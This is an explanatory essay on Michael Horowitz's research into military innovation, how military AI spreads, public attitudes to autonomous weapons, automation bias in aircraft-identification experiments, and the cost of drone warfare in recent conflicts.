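# Michael Horowitz on military AI: adoption, diffusion and the balance of power

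## The theory of who adopts new ways of fighting, and its application to AI

Michael C. Horowitz is an American political scientist who studies why some armed forces adopt new ways of fighting and others do not. He teaches political science at the University of Pennsylvania and is also a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank. He has directed Perry World House, the university's centre for global affairs, and has also been an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank in Washington. He worked in the Pentagon's policy office in 2013 on a Council fellowship and returned to the Department of Defense in April 2022. From July 2023 to August 2024 he was deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities.

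Horowitz studies how new ways of fighting shift the balance of power, meaning the distribution of military and economic strength among states. He uses "military innovation" to mean a major change in how a military organises and fights, rather than the invention of a new technology. Diffusion is the spread of an innovation or technology from its first user to other states or groups. His later work also covers two kinds of AI system. Under US policy, an autonomous weapon system is one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, with no further action from an operator. A decision-support system is software that recommends an assessment or action, which a person can accept or reject.

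The nineteenth-century French Navy shows that a military can be far better at invention than at innovation. *Power and Arms* (Larsen, 2018), drawing on Horowitz's work, recounts that between 1850 and 1880 France was first with shell guns, a steam-powered warship, an ironclad, a mechanically powered submarine and a steel hull. France gained no real advantage over Britain, because disagreements inside the navy kept the new technology out of its strategy.

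### Money and organisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) explains such cases with his adoption-capacity theory. To adopt a military innovation, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and a military that can absorb the changes in recruiting, training and operations. Together, these make up its adoption capacity. Innovations differ in how much money and organizational change they require, so the same state may adopt one quickly and fail to adopt another.

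Horowitz uses "financial intensity" to mean how much money it takes to adopt an innovation. It rises with the unit cost of the hardware, and it is higher for purely military technology than for technology that also sells on civilian markets. Unit cost matters partly because a military can afford to experiment with cheap equipment. Larsen contrasts this with the B-2 bomber, which costs one to two billion dollars apiece and so leaves little room for trial and error. Commercial demand matters because it leads firms in many countries to develop the technology for profit, whether or not any military has asked for it.

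Organizational capital, which is harder to assess, is a military's ability to change its tasks, training, promotion and structure to use an innovation. Horowitz uses three indicators of it. One is how broadly the military defines its critical task, meaning what it thinks it is for. A force that defines itself by a goal can change methods more easily than one that defines itself by a particular method. For example, *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), Horowitz's article on suicide bombing, argues that the US Army's attachment to overwhelming firepower in Vietnam led to search-and-destroy missions and body counts, and made it harder for the army to learn counterinsurgency.

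Another indicator is experimentation, for which he uses budget data. The last is organisational age. According to Hoejer's *Book Review* (2018), a close critique of the book in the Yale student journal YRIS, Horowitz counts this from the state's last change of regime or defeat in a major war, rather than from the army's founding. He draws on the economist Mancur Olson's reasoning that an organisation left undisturbed for decades acquires layers of approval and people whose careers depend on the old methods. Hoejer objects that an old organisation may have survived because it adapts well.

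Horowitz dates the spread of a military innovation from what he calls the demonstration point, when a first mover's action makes the innovation's full potential reasonably clear to everyone else. For nuclear weapons, this was Hiroshima. An innovation can develop for years before reaching that point. British tanks fought at Cambrai in 1917, but more than two decades passed before Germany combined tanks, radios and aircraft in blitzkrieg.

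Both demands slow diffusion, but they favour different states. Expensive innovations tend to entrench rich states. Innovations that force a military to reorganise tend to hurt those same states, which have the most invested in the old methods. These innovations also give the first adopter a longer first-mover advantage, the lead it keeps until others catch up. Combining the two demands produces a grid. Its bottom row follows from the same rules, though none of the book's four cases falls in it.

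| Financial intensity | Organizational capital required | Expected spread | Who gains | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Slowest; most states look for an alternative | A rich first mover with a flexible military, for a long time | Carrier warfare |
| High | Low | Slow, at the pace at which states find the money | States that are already wealthy and powerful | Nuclear weapons |
| Medium | Medium | Moderate, among industrial powers | Newcomers with industry and no old fleet to protect | Battlefleet warfare |
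| Low | High | Uneven: many can pay, few can reorganise | Young, nimble actors | Suicide terrorism |
| Low | Low | Fast and wide | Nobody for long; gaps between strong and weak narrow | None |

Adopting an innovation is only one way a state can respond to it. A state can counter it with something cheaper, as Serbian forces did with camouflage during NATO's air campaign in 1999. It can ally with the first mover or with a state able to match it, or move towards neutrality. It can also adopt in part, which usually means buying the hardware, since new equipment disrupts a military less than a new way of fighting does. Some states that could adopt choose not to. Larsen notes that Britain after Napoleon had the means to copy mass conscription, but it had allies on the continent and feared turmoil at home. The states most likely to try to adopt and fail are major powers that earlier success has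 made rich and resistant to change.

### The four cases

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which money is the barrier to adoption. Even a crude bomb is enormously powerful, so a military needs little reorganisation to benefit from one. A review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* in Strategic Studies Quarterly quotes Horowitz's argument that many states able to build the bomb chose alliance with the United States instead, accepting obligations in exchange for saving money. The price has also fallen as knowledge spread and more scientists gained nuclear experience. A poor state can invest in nuclear weapons gradually, which is not practical with a battleship.

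Battlefleet warfare, the system built around the all-big-gun battleship that Britain introduced with HMS *Dreadnought*, made moderate demands on both counts. Sailors had to learn engines and gunnery mathematics instead of rigging, but navies still fought gun duels between large ships. The new ships outclassed all earlier ones, which helped Germany. It had no large obsolete fleet to rebuild or abandon, so after a period of inferiority it gained on Britain.

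Suicide terrorism belongs in the grid because Horowitz counts it as a military innovation by non-state groups. The hardware costs very little, with Horowitz citing an estimate of $150 for a bomb. The organisational demands are harder to meet, since a group must recruit people willing to kill themselves, train them differently, and accept the loss of members. Al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed followers in the mid-1990s but still sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah, despite deep religious differences between the two groups. It also had no established methods of its own to protect. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, both older and successful with other methods, never adopted suicide terrorism.

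### Carrier warfare step by step

Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It also had the best battleship fleet in the world, and its admirals saw the carrier as a way to launch spotter planes to direct the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to the battleship and came to treat the carrier as a mobile airfield that could strike on its own. The innovation was this use of the carrier, which the British had missed. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* (2026) gives a similar account, in which the three navies had similar technology between the wars and the Royal Navy lost its early lead because it faltered in adapting its command structure and doctrine.

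By the end of the Second World War everybody knew what an aircraft carrier was for, but copying remained very hard because a navy has to run the ship, launch and recover aircraft from it, and coordinate both with the rest of the fleet. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. By 2018 China had been trying for two decades and, in Horowitz's judgement, was only starting to become competent. Most other navies gave up on carriers and either bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten American ones or relied on them for protection as US allies.

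The Soviet failure to adopt carriers doesn't fit the theory neatly. After the Second World War the naval staff wanted fifteen carriers, nine large and six small, according to The National Interest's *Russia's Aircraft Carrier Dreams Always Turn Into Disasters*. But the country was a land power, and in 1943 it had already turned down a carrier because the Red Army needed the resources. From outside, it is hard to tell whether a state is unwilling to pay for carriers or unable to operate them. Hoejer also objects, in a YRIS review, that Horowitz defines successful adoption so strictly that only the United States qualifies, and argues that France, which operates the *Charles de Gaulle*, should count.

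### Testing the theory

The book uses several kinds of evidence. It grew out of Horowitz's dissertation, also titled *The diffusion of military power*, which describes methods ranging from large statistical tests to close reading of primary sources. The nuclear chapter uses a survival model to estimate how long states go before they acquire the bomb. For suicide terrorism, Horowitz analysed the terrorist groups in a database covering 1968 to 2006. He found that very young religious groups were likely to adopt the tactic and that the likelihood fell sharply with age. Foreign occupation, the leading rival explanation, probably did not predict adoption.

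Four cases chosen to spread across the grid can show that the same two constraints operate in very different settings, but not how often the theory holds across military history. Each cell also has only one case, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the cell from the peculiarities of the case. This is a problem for nuclear weapons in particular, because they are unusual in almost every respect.

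A worse danger is circularity, in which a navy is judged to have had the organizational capital because it mastered carriers, or to have lacked it because it failed. Horowitz saw this and insisted on using his indicators to measure capacity in the period just before an innovation appears. However, he also gauges what an innovation demands by looking at the organization of its first mover. Because Hezbollah was a new group when it took up suicide bombing, suicide bombing is treated as an innovation that suits new groups. Hoejer thinks the underlying concept is so loosely defined that the reasoning remains partly circular.

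The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli reanalysed the suicide terrorism case in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and concluded that it fails to support the theory. Horowitz replied, and they restated their objections in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015). Horowitz had calculated a group's age by subtracting its founding year from 2006, so a group that formed in 1983 and lasted one year counted as 23 years old. The measure therefore tracks when a group formed, which indicates little about how bureaucratic it had become. Of the 41 groups in his data that adopted suicide attacks, 18 formed after September 11, 2001. Those groups may have adopted the attacks because they were flexible, or because suicide attacks were already the model when they formed.

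The Gillis also objected that Horowitz assumed every group wanted the tactic, and so treated every group that didn't adopt it as unable to. When they added a measure of how mechanised the enemy's army was, as a proxy for the incentive to use suicide attacks, the theory's key variable lost statistical significance in seven of nine models. Horowitz answered that suicide bombers mostly attack bases and police stations, so a count of armoured vehicles is a poor measure of their incentives, and that his core prediction concerned groups founded before and after 1981. The first point is a fair criticism of the Gillis' alternative explanation, but the second does not fix the age measure, because a group's founding date still mixes flexibility with exposure to other groups' attacks. The Gillis accept that organisation constrains military innovation in general, and drew on Horowitz's work to argue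 that it slows the spread of drone warfare.

Whether an actor wants a new capability matters for states as well as terrorist groups. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite having one of the poorest economies in the world, while South Korea dropped its programme once American protection was firm. Horowitz replies that threats may explain which states try but not which succeed. He is right about that, but his theory then explains only the limits on what states can do, and their motives have to be explained some other way.

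### AI as an enabling technology

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applied the theory to AI. It fit awkwardly because it deals with mature military innovations, and he could not yet find any that used AI. Even the first tanks of the First World War were more developed. He called AI an enabling technology, a general-purpose technology like electricity that improves many others, rather than a weapon like a missile or a submarine. AI can steer a vehicle without a crew, sort through information, or help commanders coordinate a battle. Image recognition tags holiday photographs, and Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, uses it to analyse drone video. One consequence is that rivals cannot easily see how far each has got, as they could with an aircraft carrier under construction, so governments are inclined to assume the worst.

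Horowitz asked how AI might change the character of warfare, how different militaries will use it and what internal obstacles they will face, and how it will spread. He expected it to speed up operations and perhaps make quantity matter more than quality again. He set out two scenarios for its spread rather than a single forecast.

If the AI that armies need is close to what companies already make, it will spread quickly, because firms sell their products and imitate each other, and researchers publish their methods. Google, for example, opened its TensorFlow software to the public in 2015. Moving first would then bring less of an advantage, and the contest would be more like the late nineteenth-century competition in steel and chemicals, which involved many countries, than like the space race. Militaries would end up with similar tools but use them differently. In 1940 Britain and France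 had tanks, radios and aircraft, as Germany did, but they lost the Battle of France to Germany, which had a better idea of how to combine them.

If the important uses of AI are exclusively military, rivals can copy them only through espionage or their own breakthroughs. Software that manages a battle at machine speed, for example, has no obvious civilian equivalent, and even image recognition must be hardened against hacking and deception before military use. Early adopters would keep their lead, and the competition would narrow to states such as the United States, China and Russia, though their order could still change. The leading power would run the greatest risk, since it tends to believe it is ahead until it loses its lead.

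Which scenario occurs depends largely on the cost of computing. A remotely piloted MQ-9 Reaper drone and a version that flew itself would look identical because they would differ in software, which is easy to copy. But training an advanced algorithm takes a great deal of hardware, far more than running it. If training becomes cheap, any country with a capable technology industry can make its own algorithms. If firms in most countries still can't afford it, AI will spread only through trade, agreements between governments, or theft. Horowitz allowed for a mixture, which seems the natural reading, since image recognition could spread widely while battle management stays limited to a few countries.

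His answer on organisation is the most distinctive part of the article. Project Maven was easy to adopt because it did an existing job faster. It took no prestigious post from anybody and left the services running as before. Swarms, large numbers of cheap drones that coordinate among themselves, would do the opposite. They threaten the standing of fighter pilots, who dominate the US Air Force, and the long preference for small numbers of superb machines. Horowitz pointed to the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. The US Navy passed over an armed, stealthy successor to it and bought the MQ-25, a tanker drone that refuels piloted aircraft. (Whether operators would trust such systems is a further question, on which he later ran experiments.)

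When applied to AI, the theory has to rely on its least secure evidence. Maven sits near the corner of the grid where the financial and organisational demands are both low, and the book has no case there. For cheap swarms, money is not a great obstacle but reorganisation is, and the book's only case of that kind is suicide terrorism, which the Gillis dispute.

The article also covered only narrow AI, meaning systems that do one constrained task, a boundary that general-purpose language models have since blurred. It discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most valuable tasks, only briefly. Reaching AGI first would settle the race only if it locked in a lasting lead, and Horowitz thought it unlikely that any country would get so far ahead before others caught up. He later edited, with four others, a volume of essays on the subject, *The Artificial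 General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The editors' introduction treats the race, above all between the United States and China, as a new strategic dimension of world politics. It mostly contrasts the contributors' views without choosing between them. Sarah Kreps, for example, thinks a fast and open race could reduce miscalculation, while Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger. The editors are warmest towards James Fearon's argument that AGI will not undo mutual nuclear vulnerability, which they call a work of "strategic sobriety". They add that leaders may act on what they believe about AGI whether or not it is true. The introduction gives more weight than the 2018 article did to the fear of a decisive lead, but it does not withdraw Horowitz's doubt that any country would gain one.

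### Rival accounts of how technology spreads

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea and Mauro Gilli (2019) offer a broader challenge to the idea that military technology spreads easily. They argue that weapons have become so complex since the late nineteenth century that copying them now takes far more than money, stolen blueprints and an industrial base. Much of the necessary knowledge lies in the experience of the teams that design and integrate the parts. Imperial Germany quickly closed the gap with the British dreadnought, but China struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, even with the advantages of globalisation and cyber espionage.

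Horowitz had treated stealth as an outlier, uniquely hard to copy by the standards of the past few centuries. The Gillis see that difficulty as typical of modern weapons. If they are right, his scenario of fast diffusion is true of algorithms but misleading about weapons, since a state may download an excellent vision model and still fail to build it into an aircraft that survives electronic attack. The argument applies less to simple drones made from commercial parts, which need little integration.

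In *Engines of Power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe start from Horowitz's comparison of AI with electricity but draw a different conclusion. They found that electricity affected armed forces broadly and slowly, largely through the civilian economy, and that the militaries that gained most could draw on a strong electrical industry at home. On this view, the speed at which an algorithm crosses borders is a poor guide to how soon militaries will benefit, because a country may have the latest model within weeks but need decades to train the engineers and rebuild the practices that make it useful.

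The disagreement is partly about which kind of diffusion matters. Horowitz means the spread of an innovation from one state to another, which he dates from the demonstration point. Ding and Dafoe mean the spread of a technology through a whole economy, most of which happens before any such point. Both accounts can be right about electricity, but they differ on what a military should do now. Under Horowitz's theory, the effort should go into promotion, training and force structure, while under Ding and Dafoe's, much of it should go outside the armed forces, into the industries and technical workforce they draw on.

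## Surveys and experiments on how people judge and use military AI

If a country's technical workforce matters as much as Ding and Dafoe think, it also matters whether those people are willing to do military work. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's involvement in Project Maven. The following year, Horowitz and five colleagues contacted 3,030 people with papers at the two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) replied to their survey (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues 2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Each respondent rated how far they would support or oppose researchers in their country doing two of three kinds of military work, on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

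Zhang and colleagues report average scores of −1.3 for lethal autonomous weapons, −0.3 for surveillance tools and 0.5 for logistics. Strong opposition was 58% for the weapons, 20% for surveillance and 6% for logistics. If their own organisation took up lethal autonomous weapons, 31% of respondents said they would resign or threaten to. They did not have to act on that answer, and the survey dates from 2019, before the boom in generative AI and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so it is a poor guide to today's workforce. The results do fit Horowitz's view of AI as an enabling technology, since respondents on average firmly rejected one military use but mildly favoured another.

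### How firm public opposition is

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons have argued that public revulsion carries legal weight under the Martens clause of the Hague Convention, which refers states to the "dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule exists. The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans in 2013 and found that a majority opposed such weapons. People with military ties were more opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops were the most opposed (Carpenter 2013, *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*).

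In a 2016 experiment, Horowitz tested how firm that opposition was. He put a version of Carpenter's question to a convenience sample of Americans, not a cross-section of the country. Among those given no context, 48% opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Others first read a scenario about protecting US troops, or were told that the weapons were or were not more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that public opposition means autonomous weapons violate the Martens clause.

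In her Duck of Minerva blog post *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), Carpenter objected that Horowitz's scenarios described possible advantages of autonomous weapons but no drawbacks, such as malfunctions or civilian deaths. She also argued that what people will accept under pressure is a poor measure of conscience, which is supposed to restrain them under pressure. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Horowitz replied that he had measured how framing moves opinion, as it would in a real political debate, and had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He said he had left out a scenario with inferior weapons because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed autonomous weapons by default.

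Horowitz is right that some opposition gives way when the weapons look useful, as the experiment shows, but Carpenter has the stronger argument about the Martens clause. People can think something is wrong and still accept it to save soldiers' lives, so a shift in support doesn't show what they think is right. And since no scenario made the weapons look worse, the experiment can't show how far support would fall if one did.

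Later experiments have partly filled that gap. *Algorithmic Aversion?* reports an experiment that examined worries about accidents, who bears responsibility, and the indignity of being killed by a machine. It found that attitudes depended on how error-prone people believed the weapons to be. However, according to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, existing experiments rely almost entirely on American participants and often feature "terrorist" targets, which may inflate approval.

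Horowitz later put more weight on morality. The working paper *Morally Opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey 2020) divided reactions to autonomous weapons into four types. Roughly, some people judge the weapons by military results, some judge them by moral results such as civilian deaths, some object out of moral instinct, and some doubt the technology. The published version (Horowitz and Maxey 2026) draws on two national election surveys and finds that moral conviction is widespread, but that some attitudes still depend on outcomes, above all on whether civilians are protected. This position is more careful than the one he took in 2016 because it separates people whom evidence might persuade from people whom it probably won't.

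*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the most recent broad survey, which Ipsos carried out in January 2026. It had 9,000 respondents, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries (the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland). Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system had the lowest average rating in every country, but its average fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom (3.89). A weapon used for attack would probably have scored lower.

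People's general opinion of AI predicted their answers best. Across the six uses combined, those who thought AI was good for society were much more supportive, and hawkish respondents were somewhat more so. Moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions made almost no difference to the combined score. It did lower support for the fully autonomous system, but the perceived benefits of AI were still about four times as strong a predictor. Jungherr and colleagues did not vary the context, so their survey neither confirms nor refutes the 2016 result. It does show that the opposition Carpenter and Horowitz debated applies to one use of military AI and does not extend to the rest.

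In February 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over military use of its models, a poll published by the technology-policy think tank ITIF (2026) found that 53% of Americans would let AI companies restrict uses such as autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Another 29% would require companies to give the military full access.

### Too much trust and too little

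People's opinions about military AI reveal little about what they do when a machine gives them advice. They may rely on the advice more than its accuracy warrants, which is called automation bias, or reject it despite evidence that it is reliable, which is called algorithm aversion.

Trusting automation too much and trusting it too little have both contributed to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 that together killed three people. In both, the Patriot air-defence system misidentified aircraft, and established practice favoured its automated settings. As an example of too little trust, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian,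 but the crew rejected the identification.

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). Making the machine more accurate doesn't necessarily reduce these errors. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more of them with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied, presumably because they stopped checking.

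### The nine-country experiment

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a researcher on military technology, studied who is most likely to trust AI too little or too much. They drew on the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know a little about a subject to overestimate their grasp of it. They predicted that people with no background in AI would distrust it, people with a little would trust it too much, and people with a lot would know when to check it. They therefore expected reliance on AI to rise with background and then fall.

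The 2022 experiment, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024, included 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples covered only urban adults. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wingtips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. The last five rounds were harder than the first five.

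After giving a first answer, the participant usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. The participant could then keep the first answer or switch. In a control condition, the participant received no advice and the first answer stood.

To measure background in AI, Horowitz and Kahn combined familiarity with the subject, experience such as programming, and two hard quiz questions (only 25 people got both right). In their model, the chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% for those with more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. The chance varied more with familiarity alone, rising from 19% to 29% and then falling to 22%.

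The rise is better supported than the fall. The published coefficients put the peak at about 0.42 on an index from 0 to 1, but three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 and nobody scored above about 0.9. The 16% is the equation's estimate for a score of 1. Its estimate for a score of 0.9 is nearly 19%, close to the starting point. The raw switching rates also rise and then fall, peaking near the average score, so the curve is not just a product of the equation. Still, the experiment provides little evidence that experts defer to AI less than complete novices do.

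Participants who switched answers were sometimes correcting a mistake, because the experiment randomised whether the algorithm's advice was right or wrong. Deferring to the algorithm was also reasonable given what they knew. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and could not know that even an extensively tested adviser would be wrong about half the time. The curve measures willingness to defer, and calling its peak automation bias is an interpretation.

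Horowitz and Kahn measured accuracy in a smaller analysis of participants who had done badly during practice, comparing switches that corrected a mistake with switches that introduced one. The share that corrected a mistake rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. This is better evidence than the main curve that knowing more about AI helps people use it well.

Participants' willingness to switch their answers also depended on how the adviser was described. When it was described as well tested, they switched most often for the human analyst, but when it was described as still in testing, they preferred the algorithm. People who distrusted AI in general paid little attention to how well tested the algorithm was, while those who trusted AI were more willing to follow the tested version. An army that publishes good test results may therefore persuade only the operators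 who already trust AI. Confidence in their own skill made participants less likely to take advice. Those who got every practice round right switched on AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

### Cadets and civilians

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the general public could reasonably represent the relatively junior personnel who would identify aircraft in a real conflict. Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin cast doubt on that assumption when they repeated the experiment with future officers. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets in a compulsory course at the US Military Academy at West Point to take part, and 236 completed the experiment. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the 2022 experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians.

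The main comparison uses only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the picture.

| | West Point cadets | Similar civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not follow correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Modelled chance of following advice, when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

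The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice. The advice was correct in about half of those rounds, so nobody could be misled in them. The figures in the last row are roughly twice as high because they cover only the rounds with wrong advice. They are also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI. On either measure, the cadets made the error less than half as often as the civilians. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (4.4% to 12.1% for cadets, 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians), though the cadets' figure is based on only 20 mistakes.

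The near-identical figures for rejecting correct advice are much weaker evidence than they appear. If about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds brought correct advice, the cadets "rejected" it 229 times, or in almost nine rounds out of ten. People who were good at the task can hardly have started with a wrong answer that often and refused help each time. The count must include many rounds in which cadets already had the right answer, saw the algorithm agree, and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in a first answer. They still conclude that aversion is far more common than automation bias in both groups, which the counts don't support.

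The difference in automation bias looks real, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and West Point's teaching about AI made the cadets more discerning, but accept that they cannot prove it. Nobody assigned people to West Point at random, and the academy selects its students before it trains them. The civilians came from nine countries and the cadets from one academy, and the model does not adjust for country. The civilians also answered three years earlier, before chatbots such as ChatGPT were in wide use. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is fair for the task itself, but they concede that some of the cadets' greater background in AI reflects wider exposure since 2022, and such exposure might change how anyone treats an algorithm's advice.

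Their own model does not directly support the idea that AI education explains the gap. After controlling for whether someone was a cadet, neither AI background nor skill at the task predicts fewer errors. However, the model tests only for a steady rise or fall in errors with AI background, so it could miss a curve like the one found in the nine-country experiment.

The cadets' responses to the description of the adviser give the training explanation more support. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, and cared little whether it was a human or an algorithm. The matched civilians barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. An army would want its officers to respond as the cadets did, because a tested system should be more reliable. In the experiment, though, the adviser described as well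 tested was no more likely to be right.

The cadets' opinions were similarly mixed. They were more enthusiastic than the civilians about the benefits of AI but also more worried about its dangers, and on balance they disagreed that it is more accurate than people. The military scholar Paul Lushenko found a similar mix of views in US military samples, in a 2024 study of cadets with Robert Sparrow and a 2025 experiment on trust in AI. Kahn and colleagues summarise that work as showing that respondents trusted AI in theory but held conservative views about its proper use and oversight. Lushenko's research concerns attitudes and the West Point experiment observed behaviour, so they support each other, though neither shows how experienced officers behave in combat.

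In the West Point experiment, participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so the experiment could not detect errors of omission, such as ignoring a threat because the system gave no warning. Ten rounds with an adviser that is often wrong are also unlikely to produce the complacency that might follow months of work with a system that is nearly always right. If that complacency does develop, both groups could be more vulnerable in service than they were in the experiment.

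Well-calibrated trust among individual operators may not be enough. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army's standard procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, and the fault would then lie with the organisation. In terms of Horowitz's adoption theory, training operators is only one part of organizational capital, and the procedures they work under must also change.

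Kahn and colleagues also hope that training could reduce errors of judgement in international crises, which Horowitz had examined with the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg in *Algorithms and Influence* (2022). Advice in a crisis is much harder to check than an aircraft identification, where a cadet can compare a wingtip with a guide in seconds. A leader deciding whether to retaliate has no such guide and may not learn for years whether the advice was good.

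## Evidence from recent wars, and the argument about speed and nuclear stability

Since leaving the Pentagon in 2024, Horowitz has looked to the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East for evidence that experiments can't provide, such as how cheap drones affect a fleet or an air-defence battery. In Foreign Affairs that year, he called what he saw there "precise mass", meaning weapons and sensors that are accurate but cheap enough to use in large numbers.

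### How accurate weapons became cheap

In the later Cold War the United States could not match the Soviet Union tank for tank, so it invested in a smaller number of very accurate weapons. Few other countries could do the same. Horowitz and Schwartz (2024), in *Stealth and Scale*, explain that precision strike required satellites or aircraft to find the target, a platform to carry the weapon and a guided munition to hit it. Most of these were expensive, and using them together took trained people and new doctrine. Horowitz and Schwartz scored countries on the sophistication of eight such technologies and found that the United States had kept a large lead since at least the late 1980s.

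They attribute the change to better manufacturing, wider knowledge of guidance, access to commercial satellites, and advances in autonomy and AI. Militaries can now buy much of what they once had to develop themselves. Ukraine ranks about 135th in the world in GDP per person, yet by late 2024 it could produce four million drones a year. The Houthis, the Yemeni armed group, have attacked Red Sea shipping with Iran's Shahed-136, a drone that flies into its target and explodes, and with versions they build themselves.

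*Drones and the Changing Character of War*, a US Army War College article that builds on Horowitz's, applies two old mathematical models of combat to drones, and these help to explain why numbers matter. Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each weapon multiplied by the square of the number of weapons. A side whose weapons are a tenth as effective therefore needs only about 3.2 times as many to match its opponent, provided that all of them can reach the enemy. Hughes's salvo equations fit one-way drones better. In their simplest form, the number of hits is the number of accurate shots minus the number the defence can stop. If the defence can stop 30 at once, a salvo of 30 accurate shots lands no hits and a salvo of 40 lands ten.

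By that calculation, even a drone that gets shot down uses up part of the defence. Horowitz and Schwartz therefore want a mix of cheap systems to overwhelm defences and a few stealthy, expensive ones to destroy the main target.

### One drone against one interceptor

The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran responded with missiles and thousands of one-way drones. *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, which Horowitz and Kahn wrote in the war's second week, puts the price of a Shahed drone at $35,000 and that of the Patriot missile that may shoot it down at about $4 million. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who has often written with Horowitz, gives a price for a much cheaper interceptor, the Merops (Scharre (2026)).

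| Interceptor | Price per shot | Multiple of a $35,000 drone |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot | about $4 million | 114 |
| Coyote | $125,000 | 3.6 |
| Merops | about $15,000 | 0.4 |

Suppose Iran launches 100 drones and the defenders stop 80, which Horowitz and Kahn treat as a good result. Iran spends $3.5 million, or $175,000 for each drone that gets through. An American air-launched cruise missile costs up to $2 million, though it carries a much larger warhead. If the defenders use one Patriot interceptor for each drone they stop, they spend $320 million.

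That is the worst case. A defender with the right interceptor can reverse the ratio, as the last row of the table shows. Spending $4 million is also worthwhile if it saves a radar aircraft worth $300 million. The shortage of interceptors is a harder problem. Lockheed made about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025. In *Iran and the new arithmetic of war*, Zakaria writes that the United Arab Emirates alone reportedly detected 1,422 drones and 246 missiles in eight days. Scharre estimates that the United States has used roughly half its Patriots in the war.

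Iran kept inflicting losses across the Gulf even after the campaign hit its drones on the ground. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Drone Strategy (Part 1)* cites US military estimates that the campaign damaged or destroyed as much as 85% of Iran's drone arsenal and the industry behind it.

### Whether drones have transformed war

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz said that recent conflicts "definitively show" a change in the character of warfare. Several scholars disagree. Antonio Calcara and four co-authors, including Andrea and Mauro Gilli, argued in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022) that drones are part of an old contest between forces trying to hide and forces trying to find them. They wrote that drones did well in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh where air defences were weak or badly used, and that competent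 defenders could shoot them down or jam them.

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that losses in Ukraine, though terrible, were similar to those of the world wars, and that armies still did better when they dispersed, took cover and used combined arms. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues more broadly that Western faith in unmanned systems over large numbers of troops reflects cultural bias more than the demands of war.

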